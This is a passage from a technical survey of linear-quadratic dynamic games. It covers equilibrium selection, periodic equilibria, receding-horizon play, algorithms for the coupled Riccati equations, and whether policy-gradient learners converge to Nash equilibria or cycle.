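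Cartigny and Michel propose using the limit to choose between equilibria. They treat an endless game as a long game of unknown length, so the relevant equilibrium is the one that long games without a final penalty approach. When the players are nearly equal, small differences between them can change the choice greatly. In the earlier example with dx/dt = 2x + u_1 + u_2, equal players approach gains of 1.55 each, but if player 1's weight on effort is one percent higher, the gains approach 0.26 for player 1 and 3.74 for player 2. Cartigny and Michel recognised that the equal limit is a saddle, and left open whether to accept a limit that depends on exact symmetry. With a discount rate δ, their method can also select an equilibrium in which the state grows. For equal players with effort weight r, this happens if a² + 4/r < 2aδ.

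### Equilibria that follow a timetable

The recursion may also return to its starting point after L steps:

P(1) = f(P(2)), P(2) = f(P(3)), …, P(L) = f(P(1))

The players would then rotate through L different sets of rules, although the game does not change over time. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that any such cycle of positive definite matrices gives an equilibrium of the endless game, again if every Q_i is positive definite.

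The first step is to show that the state converges to zero. Let Θ be the matrix that moves the state through one full round. A player's cost from x onwards is the cost of the round plus the cost from Θx onwards. If Θ had an eigenvalue of absolute value 1 or more, then along its eigenvector the remaining cost would be at least as high after the round as before it, which is impossible because the round has a positive cost. With the other players' timetables fixed, player i faces a one-player problem whose dynamics repeat every L steps. Such a problem has only one positive semidefinite solution that also repeats every L steps. The cycle is that solution, so each player's timetable is a best response.

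Salizzoni and colleagues found numerical evidence of a periodic equilibrium in a game whose rules do not change, and they knew of no earlier example. They did not prove that the equilibrium exists, and they caution that a slow drift can look like a cycle for a very long time. A proof would require solving the cycle's equations exactly.

That is possible in a game where two numbers trade places at every step:

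x_1(t+1) = 5x_2(t) + v_1(t) + w_1(t)

x_2(t+1) = 5x_1(t) + v_2(t) + w_2(t)

Player 1 chooses v_1 and v_2, player 2 chooses w_1 and w_2, and each player's penalty at each step is x_1² + x_2² plus its own squared controls. Each quantity moves back and forth between x_1 and x_2, and followed separately, it gives the one-number game with a = 5 and equal players. Suppose player 1 applies the larger gain to one quantity and player 2 applies the larger gain to the other. This is an equilibrium because each quantity is in equilibrium separately. As a rule for x_1 and x_2, however, it has period two. At even steps player 1 applies a gain of 4.58 to x_1 and 0.22 to x_2, and at odd steps it does the reverse. The recursion approaches this cycle if, for example, the final penalty is x_1² for player 1 and x_2² for player 2.

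### What happens in random games

Periodic equilibria therefore exist, but this example has an exchange built into it. To test games without this structure, Salizzoni and colleagues drew the matrices A, B_i, Q_i and R_i and the final weights at random. For each combination of state size and number of players, they sampled 10,000 games according to the text of their paper, or 100,000 according to a figure caption. They classified each result as converging to a fixed point, converging to a cycle, or neither.

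The recursion always converged to a fixed point when the state was a single number, but it did so in a smaller share of games as the number of state components rose. Cycles were relatively common, and a non-negligible share of games did not converge at all, although their cost matrices stayed bounded. In one game with three players and two state components, player 1's gains were still oscillating in a run of 1,000 steps. Gradient descent found a stationary equilibrium of the same game, but that equilibrium was an unstable fixed point of the recursion. Long finite games therefore may not approach a stationary equilibrium even when one exists.

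They generated games until each case had 1,000 with a cycle. Longer cycles were rarer, and cycle length depended little on the number of players or state components. In one cycle of length five, with four players and three state components, one of the five closed-loop matrices had a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) of 3.2. The state still converges to zero as the cycle repeats, because the other steps more than offset the growth from that one.

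### When convergence is certain

The conditions that Huang and colleagues gave for the finite game exclude both cycles and wandering, because they make each backward step a contraction. Without a final penalty, the cost matrices after k steps satisfy

‖P_i − P_i*‖ ≤ M ρᵏ

where P_i* is the limit, M = 2q/(1 − ‖A‖²), q is the largest norm of any Q_i, and ρ = ‖A‖ + (1 − ‖A‖)/10. For q = 1 and a starting state of length 1, this guarantees that a finite game's cost is within 0.001 of the limit after 14 steps if ‖A‖ = 0.5, but only after 216 steps if ‖A‖ = 0.95.

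The limit is a single equilibrium of the endless game, even in the four-player example that has infinitely many.

Convergence is also easier to prove when players cannot react to each other. In the continuous-time games of Cohen and Jian (2026), in *Turnpike Properties in Linear Quadratic Gaussian N-Player Differential Games*, each player controls and observes only its own noisy state, although its cost may depend on everyone's. A player's gain on its own state then comes from an ordinary one-player Riccati equation, and the others enter only through their expected positions. Under their assumptions, the expected squared difference between the finite and the long-run equilibrium, in each player's state and control together, is at most

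K (e^(−λt) + e^(−λ(T−t)))

at time t in a game of length T. The players therefore follow the long-run equilibrium closely except near the beginning and the end. Economists call this a *turnpike property*, after the way a driver on a long trip takes the motorway for most of the distance. Under stronger assumptions, Cohen and Jian show that K and λ need not depend on the number of players if one averages the squared difference over them.

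### Players who replan as they go

In *receding-horizon* play, each player solves a finite game from the current state, applies only the first control, then moves the window forward one step and solves again. Engineers call the one-player version model predictive control. If the game does not change over time, a player with a fixed window length computes the same first rule every time, so its gain stays constant.

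The window must be long enough to keep the state from growing. In the equal-player game with a = 5 and no final penalty, a two-step window gives each player a gain of 1.67, and the state grows by 67 percent per step. A three-step window raises each gain to 2.32, and the state shrinks to about a third of its size at each step.

If the recursion cycles, a longer window does not solve the problem. In the cycle of length five, the window's length determines which of the five sets of rules the players use forever. At least one window length in five gives the closed-loop matrix with spectral radius 3.2, and the state then grows without bound from almost every starting point. In the game where two numbers trade places, either set of rules shrinks the state by a factor of five per step, but neither is an equilibrium when used forever. A player assigned a gain of 4.58 would do better with about 3.15,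 because the other player will now do most of the controlling at the next step.

Players also need to assume the same final penalties. In the equal-player game with a = 5, if each player's assumed penalties lead it to expect the other to supply most of the control, both use a gain of 0.22 and the state grows by a factor of 4.56 per step. If each expects to supply most of the control itself, both use a gain of 4.58, and the state overshoots zero and grows in magnitude by a factor of 4.16 per step.

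Huang and colleagues let the players choose windows of different lengths without telling each other. Under their conditions, the system is stable for any choice of windows, and each player's cost from x(0) differs from its cost in the limiting equilibrium by at most M ρᵀ ‖x(0)‖², where T is the shortest window. Each player can therefore calculate in advance a window long enough to keep this difference below a chosen tolerance, provided the others use windows at least as long.

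A long window can raise a player's cost when the others use short ones. Huang and colleagues tested this in a discounted four-player game with targets, which does not satisfy their conditions. When players 1 to 3 looked 5 steps ahead, player 4's cost was 198 with a window of 6 steps but 1,752 with one of 400, compared with 1,016 in the limiting equilibrium. A player with a 400-step window calculates as if everyone else were also looking 400 steps ahead, so its rule is not a best response to what they actually do. With windows of 5, 5, 5 and 6 steps, all four players had lower costs than in the limiting equilibrium. But when player 4 looked only 2 steps ahead, the system became unstable, the only such case among the 1,596 combinations they tried.

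Benenati and Grammatico (2026), in *Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games as Receding-Horizon Variational Inequalities*, avoid the dependence on window length by starting from a known equilibrium of the endless game. They use the equilibrium's cost matrices as the final weights and its gains to predict what the opponents will do within the window. Replanning then produces the same rule as the endless game, and the state converges to zero. The method requires solving the endless game first, so it does not help find an equilibrium. For open-loop plans, they use the same idea to keep the system stable when the players also face constraints, which the Riccati equations alone cannot handle.

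## Which algorithms find an equilibrium when the game is known?

Finding an equilibrium of an infinite-horizon game requires solving the coupled algebraic Riccati equations. Most algorithms start from a guess and improve it iteratively. They return one equilibrium if they converge, but it is usually impossible to know beforehand whether they will. Algebraic methods return every equilibrium but work only for very small games, and other methods return strategies that are only close to an equilibrium. All of these methods need the system matrices and every player's cost matrices. *On Data-based Nash Equilibria in LQ Nonzero-sum Differential Games* (2026) notes this requirement for several continuous-time algorithms.

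### Responding to the other players' current rules

Best-response iteration follows directly from the definition of an equilibrium:

1. Start with some gains K_1, …, K_N.
2. For each player i, hold the others' gains fixed, solve player i's own Riccati equation and replace K_i with the best response.
3. Repeat until the gains stop changing.

The players can update their gains in turn, each responding to the latest gains, or all at once. In the equal-player game with a = 5, this choice determines whether the gains converge when both start at zero. If the players take turns, player 1 first chooses 4.81, player 2 responds with 0.10, and the gains converge to 4.58 and 0.22. The player who moves first ends up providing nearly all the control effort. If they update at once, both choose 4.81, then both choose 0.10, and they eventually alternate between both using 4.58 and both using 0.22. They never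 reach an equilibrium because they always use the same gain as each other, while the best response to 4.58 is 0.22 and vice versa.

Lyapunov iteration replaces the Riccati equation with a linear one. Li and Gajic published it for continuous time in 1995, in the work whose uniqueness claim Engwerda later disproved. Given stabilising gains, each player computes the cost matrix of the current rules from the Lyapunov equation

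A_clᵀ P_i + P_i A_cl = −(Q_i + K_iᵀ R_i K_i)

and then sets K_i = R_i⁻¹ B_iᵀ P_i. A round requires N such equations, which one can solve separately. In discrete time, P_i comes from the cost-to-go equation. Each player then puts this P_i and the others' gains from the previous round into the best-response formula.

*Nash equilibria for linear quadratic discrete-time dynamic games*, by Nortmann, Monti and colleagues, proposes four algorithms. In each, every player updates its rule by solving either a Lyapunov or a Riccati equation. Huang and colleagues describe the four as policy or value iterations. *Policy iteration* alternates between computing the full cost of the current rules and improving the rules. *Value iteration* updates the cost matrices by only one step in each round.

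### Updating all the rules together

The policy iteration of Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, computes all the new gains jointly:

1. Compute every P_i from the current, stabilising gains.
2. Build Φ and g from these matrices, as in the finite game, and solve Φ K = g for all the new gains.
3. Repeat until the gains stop changing.

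The new gains are an equilibrium of a game in which the players choose new actions for one step and then return to their old rules. If step 1 instead applies the cost update once to the previous P_i, the method becomes value iteration, which is the backward recursion of a finite-horizon game run for many steps. Value iteration doesn't need a stabilising start.

Guan and colleagues compare their algorithm with the Gauss-Newton policy gradient, which rescales each player's gradient with two matrices:

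K_i ← K_i − η (R_i + B_iᵀ P_i B_i)⁻¹ ∇J_i Σ⁻¹

Here η is the step size, ∇J_i is the gradient of player i's cost with respect to its own gain, and Σ is the covariance of the state summed over time. With one player and η = 1/2, the Gauss-Newton update is exactly policy iteration. With several players and η = 1/2, it is the discrete Lyapunov update above, in which each player responds to the others' old gains. Policy iteration uses their new gains, so it requires solving a linear system with one unknown for every entry of every player's gain matrix. A Gauss-Newton player can compute its own update once it has its gradient.

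### Which equilibria attract an algorithm?

One round of an algorithm changes the gains from K to T(K), and an equilibrium K* satisfies T(K*) = K*. If the gains differ from K* by a small error e, the error after the next round is approximately J e, where J is the matrix of derivatives of T at K*. The algorithm converges to K* from every nearby start if all eigenvalues of J are below 1 in absolute value. If any eigenvalue is above 1 in absolute value, the algorithm moves away from K* from almost every nearby start.

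Nortmann and colleagues discuss local criteria of this type for their four algorithms. Huang and colleagues point out the drawback that J depends on K*, the equilibrium one is looking for. The test can show afterwards why a run failed, or which equilibria an algorithm will miss, but it cannot guarantee success in advance.

For the game with two equal players, J is small enough to work out by hand. The table gives the factor by which each round eventually multiplies a small error.

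| Update | a = 1, only equilibrium | a = 5, equal gains | a = 5, one player works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response or Lyapunov, all at once | 0.65 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| Best response or Lyapunov, in turn | 0.43 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Policy iteration | 0.22 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| Value iteration | 0.29 | 1.62 | 0.23 |

Best-response and Lyapunov iteration have the same convergence factors near an equilibrium. At the equilibrium, each player's gain K_i already minimises that player's cost, so a small error in K_i has no first-order effect on P_i. Solving the full Riccati equation therefore gives no faster local convergence than solving the linear Lyapunov equation.

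At a = 5, all these methods move away from the equilibrium in which the players' gains are equal, although it has the lowest total cost of the three. Policy and value iteration still reach it if the two players start exactly alike. For a two-player example with three equilibria, *Game Theoretic and Data-Driven Methods for Dynamic Decisions* (Nortmann, 2024) maps the regions of starting gains from which the iterations converge and reports a run that ended in a cycle.

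### How the methods compare in experiments

Guan and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with two players and 1,000 with four. Each game had four state components and two controls per player, and every system was stable without control, so all gains could start at zero. A run counted as a success if it reached the equilibrium that value iteration had found. The comparison included the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient only by Σ⁻¹.

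| Method | Successes, two players | Average rounds | Successes, four players | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration | 960 | 7 | 945 | 7 |
| Gauss-Newton, step 1/2 | 880 | 161 | 8 | 1,259 |
| Natural policy gradient, step 0.1 | 5 | 139 | 0 | – |

Guan and colleagues suspect that the gradient methods overshoot because each player responds to rules that the others are about to change. The one-number game supports this explanation. With four equal players, a = 1 and all weights 1, the game has only one equilibrium. If the state is too large, all four players try to correct the whole excess at the same time. A Gauss-Newton round with step 1/2 multiplies an error shared by all players by −1.67, so the gains overshoot the equilibrium by more each round. Policy iteration multiplies the largest remaining component of the error by only 0.08.

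A smaller step can prevent the swings. With a step of 0.1, the Gauss-Newton method converges in the same four-player game, though each round removes only about 9 percent of the slowest-shrinking part of the error. Guan and colleagues kept each method's step size fixed across all the random games, so the low success rates partly reflect a lack of tuning. They consider it an advantage that policy iteration has no step size, since tuning one for each game can be laborious.

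In a separate game with two players and two state components, policy iteration also took less computing time than the gradient methods. When the starting gains were farther from the equilibrium, the other two methods reached it but the natural policy gradient did not. All this evidence is numerical, and a theoretical comparison of the convergence rates remains open.

### Newton's method

Newton's method treats the coupled equations as one system and solves a linear approximation of it in each round. For continuous time, let E_i be the value of the right-hand side of player i's Riccati equation at the current matrices, which is zero at a solution. The corrections D_i to the matrices P_i then solve

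A_clᵀ D_i + D_i A_cl − (sum over j ≠ i of P_i S_j D_j + D_j S_j P_i) = −E_i

where S_j = B_j R_j⁻¹ B_jᵀ. Leaving out the sum gives Lyapunov iteration. The sum accounts for how the other players' corrections affect player i, and it makes all the corrections depend on one another. With ten players and 20 state components, Newton's method has to solve for 2,100 unknowns at once, compared with ten separate problems of 210 for Lyapunov iteration.

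Near a solution, Newton's method roughly doubles the number of correct digits each round. In the game dx/dt = 2x + u_1 + u_2 with all weights 1, starting from gains of 3 and 1, it gives player 1 gains of 4, 3.75 and 3.7321 in its first three rounds, and after four rounds the error is below 0.00000001. Lyapunov iteration approaches the same equilibrium, but after four rounds player 2's gain is still off by 0.11.

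Newton's method can also converge to an equilibrium that the other algorithms move away from. But it may converge to a solution that does not stabilise the system, so one has to check the result.

Mukaidani (2006), in *A Numerical Analysis of the Nash Strategy for Weakly Coupled Large-Scale Systems*, applies the method to games where each player controls their own subsystem and a small number ε scales the links between subsystems, such as those between areas of a power grid. He computes the starting guess by ignoring the links and solving each player's own Riccati equation. He proves fast convergence for small enough ε and gives a sufficient condition that can be checked at the starting guess, without knowing the equilibrium. To avoid solving the large linear system directly, he uses a second iteration that handles each player separately. The proofs do not extend to strongly coupled games.

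*NashOpt* (2025), a Python library by Alberto Bemporad, uses nonlinear least squares to search for gains that minimise the violation of the equilibrium conditions. It starts from the gains that a single controller would choose to minimise the sum of all the players' costs. In the equal-player game with a = 5, both starting gains are 2.41, close to the equilibrium where both gains are 2.34. Starting from different gains may lead to another equilibrium.

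### Finding every equilibrium

The coupled Riccati equations are polynomial equations, so one can try to eliminate the unknowns one by one. In the game dx/dt = 2x + u_1 + u_2, player 1's equation gives

k_2 = (1 + 4k_1 − k_1²) / (2k_1)

Substituting this into player 2's equation leaves

3k_1⁴ − 16k_1³ + 18k_1² − 1 = 0

The roots are 3.73, 1.55, 0.27 and −0.22. The first three belong to the three equilibria, and the last does not stabilise the system.

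In 2015, Possieri and Sassano used algebraic geometry to carry out such an elimination for continuous-time games with several state components, leaving a polynomial in one unknown. A computer finds its roots numerically and discards those that are complex or don't stabilise the system. A finite list of roots can't describe all the equilibria of a game that has infinitely many, such as the one in which rotating both gain matrices gives another equilibrium.

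The number of possible solutions grows quickly with the number of players and state components. With N players and n state components, there are N n(n+1)/2 quadratic equations in as many unknowns, and they can have up to 2^(N n(n+1)/2) isolated solutions. The limit is 64 for two players and two state components, and 262,144 for three of each.

In discrete time, Salizzoni and colleagues used a Gröbner basis to obtain the fifth-degree polynomial for the scalar two-player game. With three players, they had only three cubic equations with at most 27 solutions, but their software did not seem to converge. They attribute this to the exponential complexity of Buchberger's algorithm, the standard method for computing a Gröbner basis. The intermediate polynomials can become very large even when the system has few solutions.

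Benenati and Grammatico mention another approach for continuous-time games, which relates equilibria to invariant subspaces (subspaces that a linear map sends into themselves).

Equilibria are easier to find when the state is a single number. Once the closed-loop factor is known, each player has only two candidate gains, one heavy and one light. The algorithm of Cavalagli and colleagues tries all 2^N assignments of these gains to the N players and solves one equation in one unknown for each. That means 128 equations for seven players and more than a million for 20. If the players are identical, only the number of heavy gains matters, so about N/2 equations are enough, plus an explicit formula for the equilibrium with equal gains.

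A solver has to look for more than one root of each equation. With three equal players, all weights 1 and a = 3.3, each of the three assignments with one heavy gain has two equilibria. A solver that stopped at the first root would find only four of the game's seven equilibria.

For very large games, Engwerda developed an algorithm for the narrower problem of determining whether a continuous-time game whose state is a single number has no equilibrium, one or several. If there is exactly one, the algorithm computes it. It needs only the lowest three of the 2^N curves that correspond to the assignments. The main calculation is finding a zero of a function of one variable between known bounds. The algorithm took less than a second for games with up to 100,000 players.

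### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Nortmann relaxes the conditions for an equilibrium. The players' gains still have to satisfy Φ K = g, but the cost equation becomes an inequality:

P_i ⪰ Q_i + K_iᵀ R_i K_i + A_clᵀ P_i A_cl

The symbol ⪰ means that the left side minus the right side is positive semidefinite, so P_i is an upper bound on player i's cost rather than the cost itself. Any solution is an exact equilibrium of a nearby game with somewhat higher state costs. In the original game, no player can lower their cost by more than some ε by deviating alone, provided the deviation keeps the state shrinking by at least a chosen factor α per step. Replacing P_i on the left with P_i/β² also forces the state to shrink by more than a factor β in the long run.

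The amount ε can be large. Nortmann's example is a monetary union in which two national budget deficits and a common interest rate affect the price difference between two countries. With β = 1.5, the approximate rules reduce the difference to 48 percent of its size at each step, compared with 82 percent at the exact equilibrium. Country 1 bears most of the cost of this faster reduction. Its cost rises from 0.36 to 1.28, and it could lower it by 0.92 by changing only its own rule. A bound available before the calculation guarantees only that this decrease is at most about 65.

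### How hard is the problem?

The inequalities still contain products of unknown matrices. Nortmann converts the approximate problem into one with bilinear or rank constraints, and notes that such problems are generally NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problems that arise from LQ games might be an easier special case. None of the works discussed here proves how hard it is to compute one exact equilibrium of an infinite-horizon LQ game, or to decide whether one exists. An algorithm can decide existence in principle, because the conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities, but general algorithms for such systems can take exponential time.

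Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, write that smooth dynamic games can be solved in polynomial time, and give LQ games as an example. The claim holds for finite-horizon LQ games, which require solving one linear system per step. It does not follow for infinite-horizon games, because the number of iterations has no general bound and the algorithm may never converge. Any algorithm that lists every equilibrium also needs exponential time in the worst case, because a game with N players can have 2^N − 1 equilibria.

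### Nonlinear games

Fast solutions of finite LQ games are also useful when the real game is not linear. *iLQGames*, the solver mentioned at the start, repeats the following steps:

1. Simulate the game under the current rules to get a trajectory of states and controls.
2. Along that trajectory, replace the dynamics with a linear approximation and each player's cost with a quadratic one.
3. Solve the resulting finite LQ game, whose matrices change from step to step, by working backwards.
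4. Adjust the rules towards the solution and repeat until the trajectory stops changing.

The result is at best a local equilibrium and depends on the starting trajectory. The approximate games can also lack the properties that make LQ games tractable. For example, a penalty for driving close to another car is not convex, so the Q_i of a local approximation may have negative eigenvalues.

Li and colleagues also discuss differential dynamic programming, which likewise works backwards along a trajectory, and Newton-type methods that solve all the players' optimality conditions together. They write that these methods usually converge stably but scale poorly with the number of players, and may produce inferior rules when the dynamics and objectives are complex.

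Li and colleagues instead use LQ approximations to train neural networks. At each sampled state, their method builds one LQ game around the path that the current networks would produce. In their experiments, each game is only 10 or 20 steps long. The method then adds a penalty to each player's cost for departing from the first control of that game's equilibrium. This avoids running iLQGames to convergence at every state, and the trained networks can act in real time. In tests on a line of vehicles and a six-player basketball formation, they report faster and more stable training than with existing multi-agent learning methods.

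## Do players who follow their own cost gradients reach equilibrium?

Players who follow their own cost gradients may not reach equilibrium in an infinite-horizon game. If their gains converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, but some equilibria repel the players from almost every nearby starting point. The players may then reach a different equilibrium or cycle. Smaller steps do not help, because the problem comes from each player following the gradient of a different cost.

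### Each player's gradient

In simultaneous policy gradient, every player changes its gain in the direction that lowers its own cost fastest, treating the others' current gains as fixed. All players update at once:

K_i ← K_i − η_i ∇J_i(K_1, …, K_N)

where η_i is player i's step size. This is the plain gradient, without the rescaling of the natural and Gauss-Newton versions.

To find ∇J_i, suppose that player i changes K_i by a small matrix D. In state x its control then changes by −D x. Its effort cost at that step changes by 2xᵀDᵀR_i K_i x. The next state changes by −B_i D x, which changes its later costs by −2xᵀDᵀB_iᵀP_i A_cl x. Adding these terms over all the states the system visits gives

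∇J_i = 2 (R_i K_i − B_iᵀ P_i A_cl) Σ

where Σ, the state covariance, is the expected sum of x(t) x(t)ᵀ over time. Only the starting state is random. If the state is a single number, all weights are 1 and x(0) = 1, the formula becomes

dJ_i/dk_i = 2 [k_i (1 − c²) − (1 + k_i²) c] / (1 − c²)²

where c = a − k_1 − k_2 is the factor by which the state shrinks at each step.

### Every resting point is an equilibrium

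If Σ has full rank, player i's gradient is zero only when R_i K_i = B_iᵀ P_i A_cl. This is the optimality condition from the coupled Riccati equations, whose stabilising solutions are Nash equilibria when every Q_i is positive definite. Stabilising gains are therefore a Nash equilibrium if every player's gradient is zero. The converse also holds, because each player's gain minimises its own cost at an equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues proved this in 2019, using the corresponding result of Fazel and colleagues for the LQR.

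The rank condition ensures that the states the system visits span the whole state space. If the state stayed on a single line, a player's cost would not depend on the player's response to states off that line, so the gradient could vanish at a poor gain. Initial states that vary in every direction are enough to prevent this.

Gradient learners in other games can settle at points that are not equilibria. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, describe a family of such games. In one of them, two players choose numbers y_1 and y_2, and their costs are

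y_1² + 3y_1y_2 for player 1, and −y_2²/2 − y_1y_2 for player 2

With small steps, the players converge to y_1 = y_2 = 0 from any start. This point is not an equilibrium, because when y_1 = 0, player 2's cost is −y_2²/2, which is highest at y_2 = 0. In LQ games, every point where all the players' gradients are zero is an equilibrium, even though the costs are not convex in the gains.

For a single player, this property is nearly enough to ensure that gradient descent reaches the optimum. Each small step lowers the player's cost, and descent can stop only at the optimum. With several players, one player's step can raise another's cost, and in general there is no single quantity that all their steps are guaranteed to lower.

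### How an equilibrium can repel the learners

The eigenvalue test from the previous section also applies here, but J, the *Jacobian*, is now the matrix of derivatives of all the players' stacked gradients with respect to all the gains, evaluated at the equilibrium. If all players use the step size η, one round turns a small error e into approximately (I − ηJ) e. The error shrinks for small enough η if every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part, but if any eigenvalue has a negative real part, errors in some directions grow however small η is.

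For a single player, J is the matrix of second derivatives of one cost. It is symmetric, and at a minimum it has no negative eigenvalues. In a game, each player's rows of J come from a different cost. With two players and one gain each,

J = [[m_1, n_1], [n_2, m_2]]

where m_i measures how player i's gradient responds to its own gain and n_i how it responds to the other player's. At an equilibrium each player is at a minimum of its own cost, so m_1 and m_2 are positive in all but borderline cases. This places no limit on n_1 and n_2. If n_1 n_2 is greater than m_1 m_2, the determinant is negative and so is one of the eigenvalues. The equilibrium is then a *saddle*: errors shrink in some directions and grow in others.

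The slope of player i's best response is −n_i/m_i, so an equilibrium of this small game is a saddle exactly when the product of the two slopes exceeds 1. In a zero-sum game n_2 = −n_1, so no equilibrium is a saddle. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) proved convergence for three gradient methods in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*.

A saddle still has some starting points that lead to it, but Mazumdar and colleagues proved that they are exceptional. Their argument has four steps:

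1. The gradients vary smoothly with the gains wherever the gains are stabilising, so near the equilibrium some constant L bounds how fast they change.
2. With step sizes below 1/L, the update is one-to-one and has a smooth inverse near the equilibrium.
3. By the stable manifold theorem, a standard result on dynamical systems, gains that stay close to the saddle for ever must lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of gains. Such a surface has zero volume.
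4. A start that leads to the saddle must reach this surface after some number of rounds. Tracing the surface back through the smooth inverse, one round at a time, only ever gives sets of zero volume, and all of them together still have zero volume.

Players who choose their first gains at random from a small ball around the saddle therefore fail to converge to it with probability 1. The 2018 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues shows that in games with smooth costs, learners with unbiased but noisy gradient estimates also avoid saddles, provided the noise pushes in every direction and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

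### The one-number game with a = 5

The equal-player game with a = 5 has one equilibrium with equal gains and two in which one player supplies nearly all the control. The table compares them with the only equilibrium at a = 1, for x(0) = 1.

| Equilibrium | Best-response slope of player 1 | Best-response slope of player 2 | Eigenvalues of J | Effect on gradient learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, equal gains | −0.65 | −0.65 | 8.04 and 1.69 | attracts |
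| a = 5, equal gains | −1.08 | −1.08 | 38.3 and −1.54 | saddle |
| a = 5, player 1 works | −1.04 | −0.57 | 52.5 and 1.71 | attracts |

The equilibrium in which player 2 works has the same eigenvalues as the one in which player 1 works.

Subtracting one player's gradient from the other's shows what happens near the saddle. In each round, the difference k_1 − k_2 is multiplied by

1 + 2η (5c − 1) / (1 − c²)²

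The difference between the players' gains therefore grows whenever c is above 0.2, and c is 0.324 at the equilibrium with equal gains. With η = 0.01, a difference there grows by 1.5 percent per round and doubles in about 45 rounds, while an error in the sum of the gains shrinks by 38 percent per round. The total amount of control thus settles quickly, but the players' shares of it slowly become more unequal.

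The drift occurs because player i incurs a cost of (1 + k_i²) x² at each step. While the state is nonzero, the player with the larger gain has the higher cost, so it benefits more from driving the state to zero faster. It raises its gain, and the other player lowers its own. At the two unequal equilibria, c is exactly 0.2 and the difference stops changing.

If the players start with exactly equal gains, the gains stay equal and can reach the saddle, so the line k_1 = k_2 is the exceptional set in this game. From any other stabilising start, sufficiently small steps lead to the equilibrium in which the player that began with the larger gain supplies nearly all the control. The gains cannot cycle here, because there are only two of them and raising one player's gain always raises the other player's gradient.

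Using different step sizes for the two players would not make the saddle attractive, because this only multiplies each row of J by a positive number, which leaves the sign of the determinant unchanged. The same is true of natural and Gauss-Newton gradients in this game.

If the players share one cost, following the gradient away from a saddle lowers that cost, but in this game it raises their total cost from 14.4 to 24.0.

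Two equilibria of this game attract gradient learners, so gradient learning does not fail completely. Nearly every two-player game whose state is a single number has at least one such equilibrium. The existence proof for those games gives an equilibrium where the function h falls from positive to negative. At such a crossing the product of the slopes is at most 1, and the equilibrium attracts unless the product is exactly 1. Apart from borderline cases, then, a game in which every equilibrium repels gradient learners must have more than two players or more than one state component.

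### Random games and cycles

To find out how common saddles are, Mazumdar and colleagues generated games with two players, two state components and one control per player. They drew the entries of A uniformly between 0 and 1 and used

B_1 = (1, 1), B_2 = (b, 1), R_1 = 0.01, R_2 = r

Q_1 = [[0.01, 0], [0, 1]], Q_2 = [[1, 0], [0, q]]

When b = 0 and q is small, player 2 cares mostly about the first component but can directly affect only the second, which is the one player 1 cares about. For each setting of b, q and r, the researchers drew 1,000 matrices A, computed an equilibrium by Lyapunov iteration and checked the eigenvalues of J numerically.

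In each setting, between 0 and 25 percent of the games had a saddle at the computed equilibrium. With b = 0, the share was at least 5 percent for every q and r tested and peaked at about 25 percent near r = 0.35 and q = 0.01. The 2018 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues reports the same range for b = 0, using averages over ten repetitions.

Two of the 2019 results are hard to reconcile. With q = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the researchers found no saddles as b varied between −0.5 and 0.5. That range includes b = 0, where they reported saddles in at least 5 percent of games.

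They then ran policy gradient on two of the games with q = 0.147, r = 0.01 and b = 0. In one of them,

A = [[0.511, 0.064], [0.533, 0.993]]

and the reported eigenvalues of J are 9.76, 0.54 and −0.01 ± 0.08i. The complex pair has a negative real part, so gains near the equilibrium spiral outwards. The players started within 0.25 of the equilibrium and used a step size of 0.05. Their gains moved away from it and approached the same cycle from different starts.

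In some simpler games, such as rock-paper-scissors under the multiplicative weights learning rule, learners cycle but their average strategy over time is an equilibrium. In the LQ games, even the time averages did not converge to the equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues also observed a cycle after adding a third player to the game above. The evidence for all the cycles in LQ games is numerical.

Recalculating J from the published matrices gives smaller eigenvalues for this game but the same pattern of signs. The recalculation also shows that the instability depends on the starting states. In the experiment x(0) was either (1, 1) or (1, 1.1), so the starting states lay almost on one line. If they are instead spread evenly in all directions, all four eigenvalues have positive real parts and the same equilibrium attracts the learners. The starting states affect the gradients through Σ but not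 the equilibrium. The natural policy gradient removes Σ, and with small steps it also converges to this equilibrium from nearby.

The second game, with A = [[0.588, 0.028], [0.570, 0.056]], fails the same check. The reported eigenvalues include −0.21 and −0.06, but the published matrices give four positive ones, so one of the published numbers may be a misprint. The smallest recalculated eigenvalue is so close to zero that, with a step size of 0.05, the slowest-shrinking error would take well over 100,000 rounds to halve. In experiments on this game by Guan and colleagues, both the natural and the Gauss-Newton gradient reached the equilibrium from a nearby start, which is consistent with the recalculation but does not test the plain gradient.

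### How much the 2019 result covers

The theorem shows that policy gradient has no general guarantee of converging to a given equilibrium, even when the players start near it, but it does not establish how often they fail to reach any equilibrium.

Mazumdar and colleagues write as if an equilibrium always exists when the costs are positive definite and at least one player can stabilise the system. The four-component game described earlier meets both conditions but has no equilibrium in linear, time-invariant rules. The counterexamples still hold, because their equilibria were computed and therefore exist.

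Their method also finds only one equilibrium per game. They call the saddle "the only stationary point of the dynamics", but they did not check whether the games had other equilibria. So 25 percent is the largest share of games in which the equilibrium they found was a saddle, and in some of those games the learners may reach another equilibrium, as they do at a = 5.

The search can also miss saddles. It would not have found the equal-gain equilibrium at a = 5, because Lyapunov iteration moves away from that saddle, just as gradient learners do. The experiment may therefore understate how many games have a saddle, although it overstates how many have no equilibrium that gradient learners can reach.

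### Later evidence and a partial remedy

Li and colleagues reproduced the cycling in a two-player LQ game of their own and found a way to stop it. They choose a guiding gain G_i for each player and add a penalty for departing from it to the player's cost at every step:

ρ xᵀ (K_i − G_i)ᵀ R_i (K_i − G_i) x

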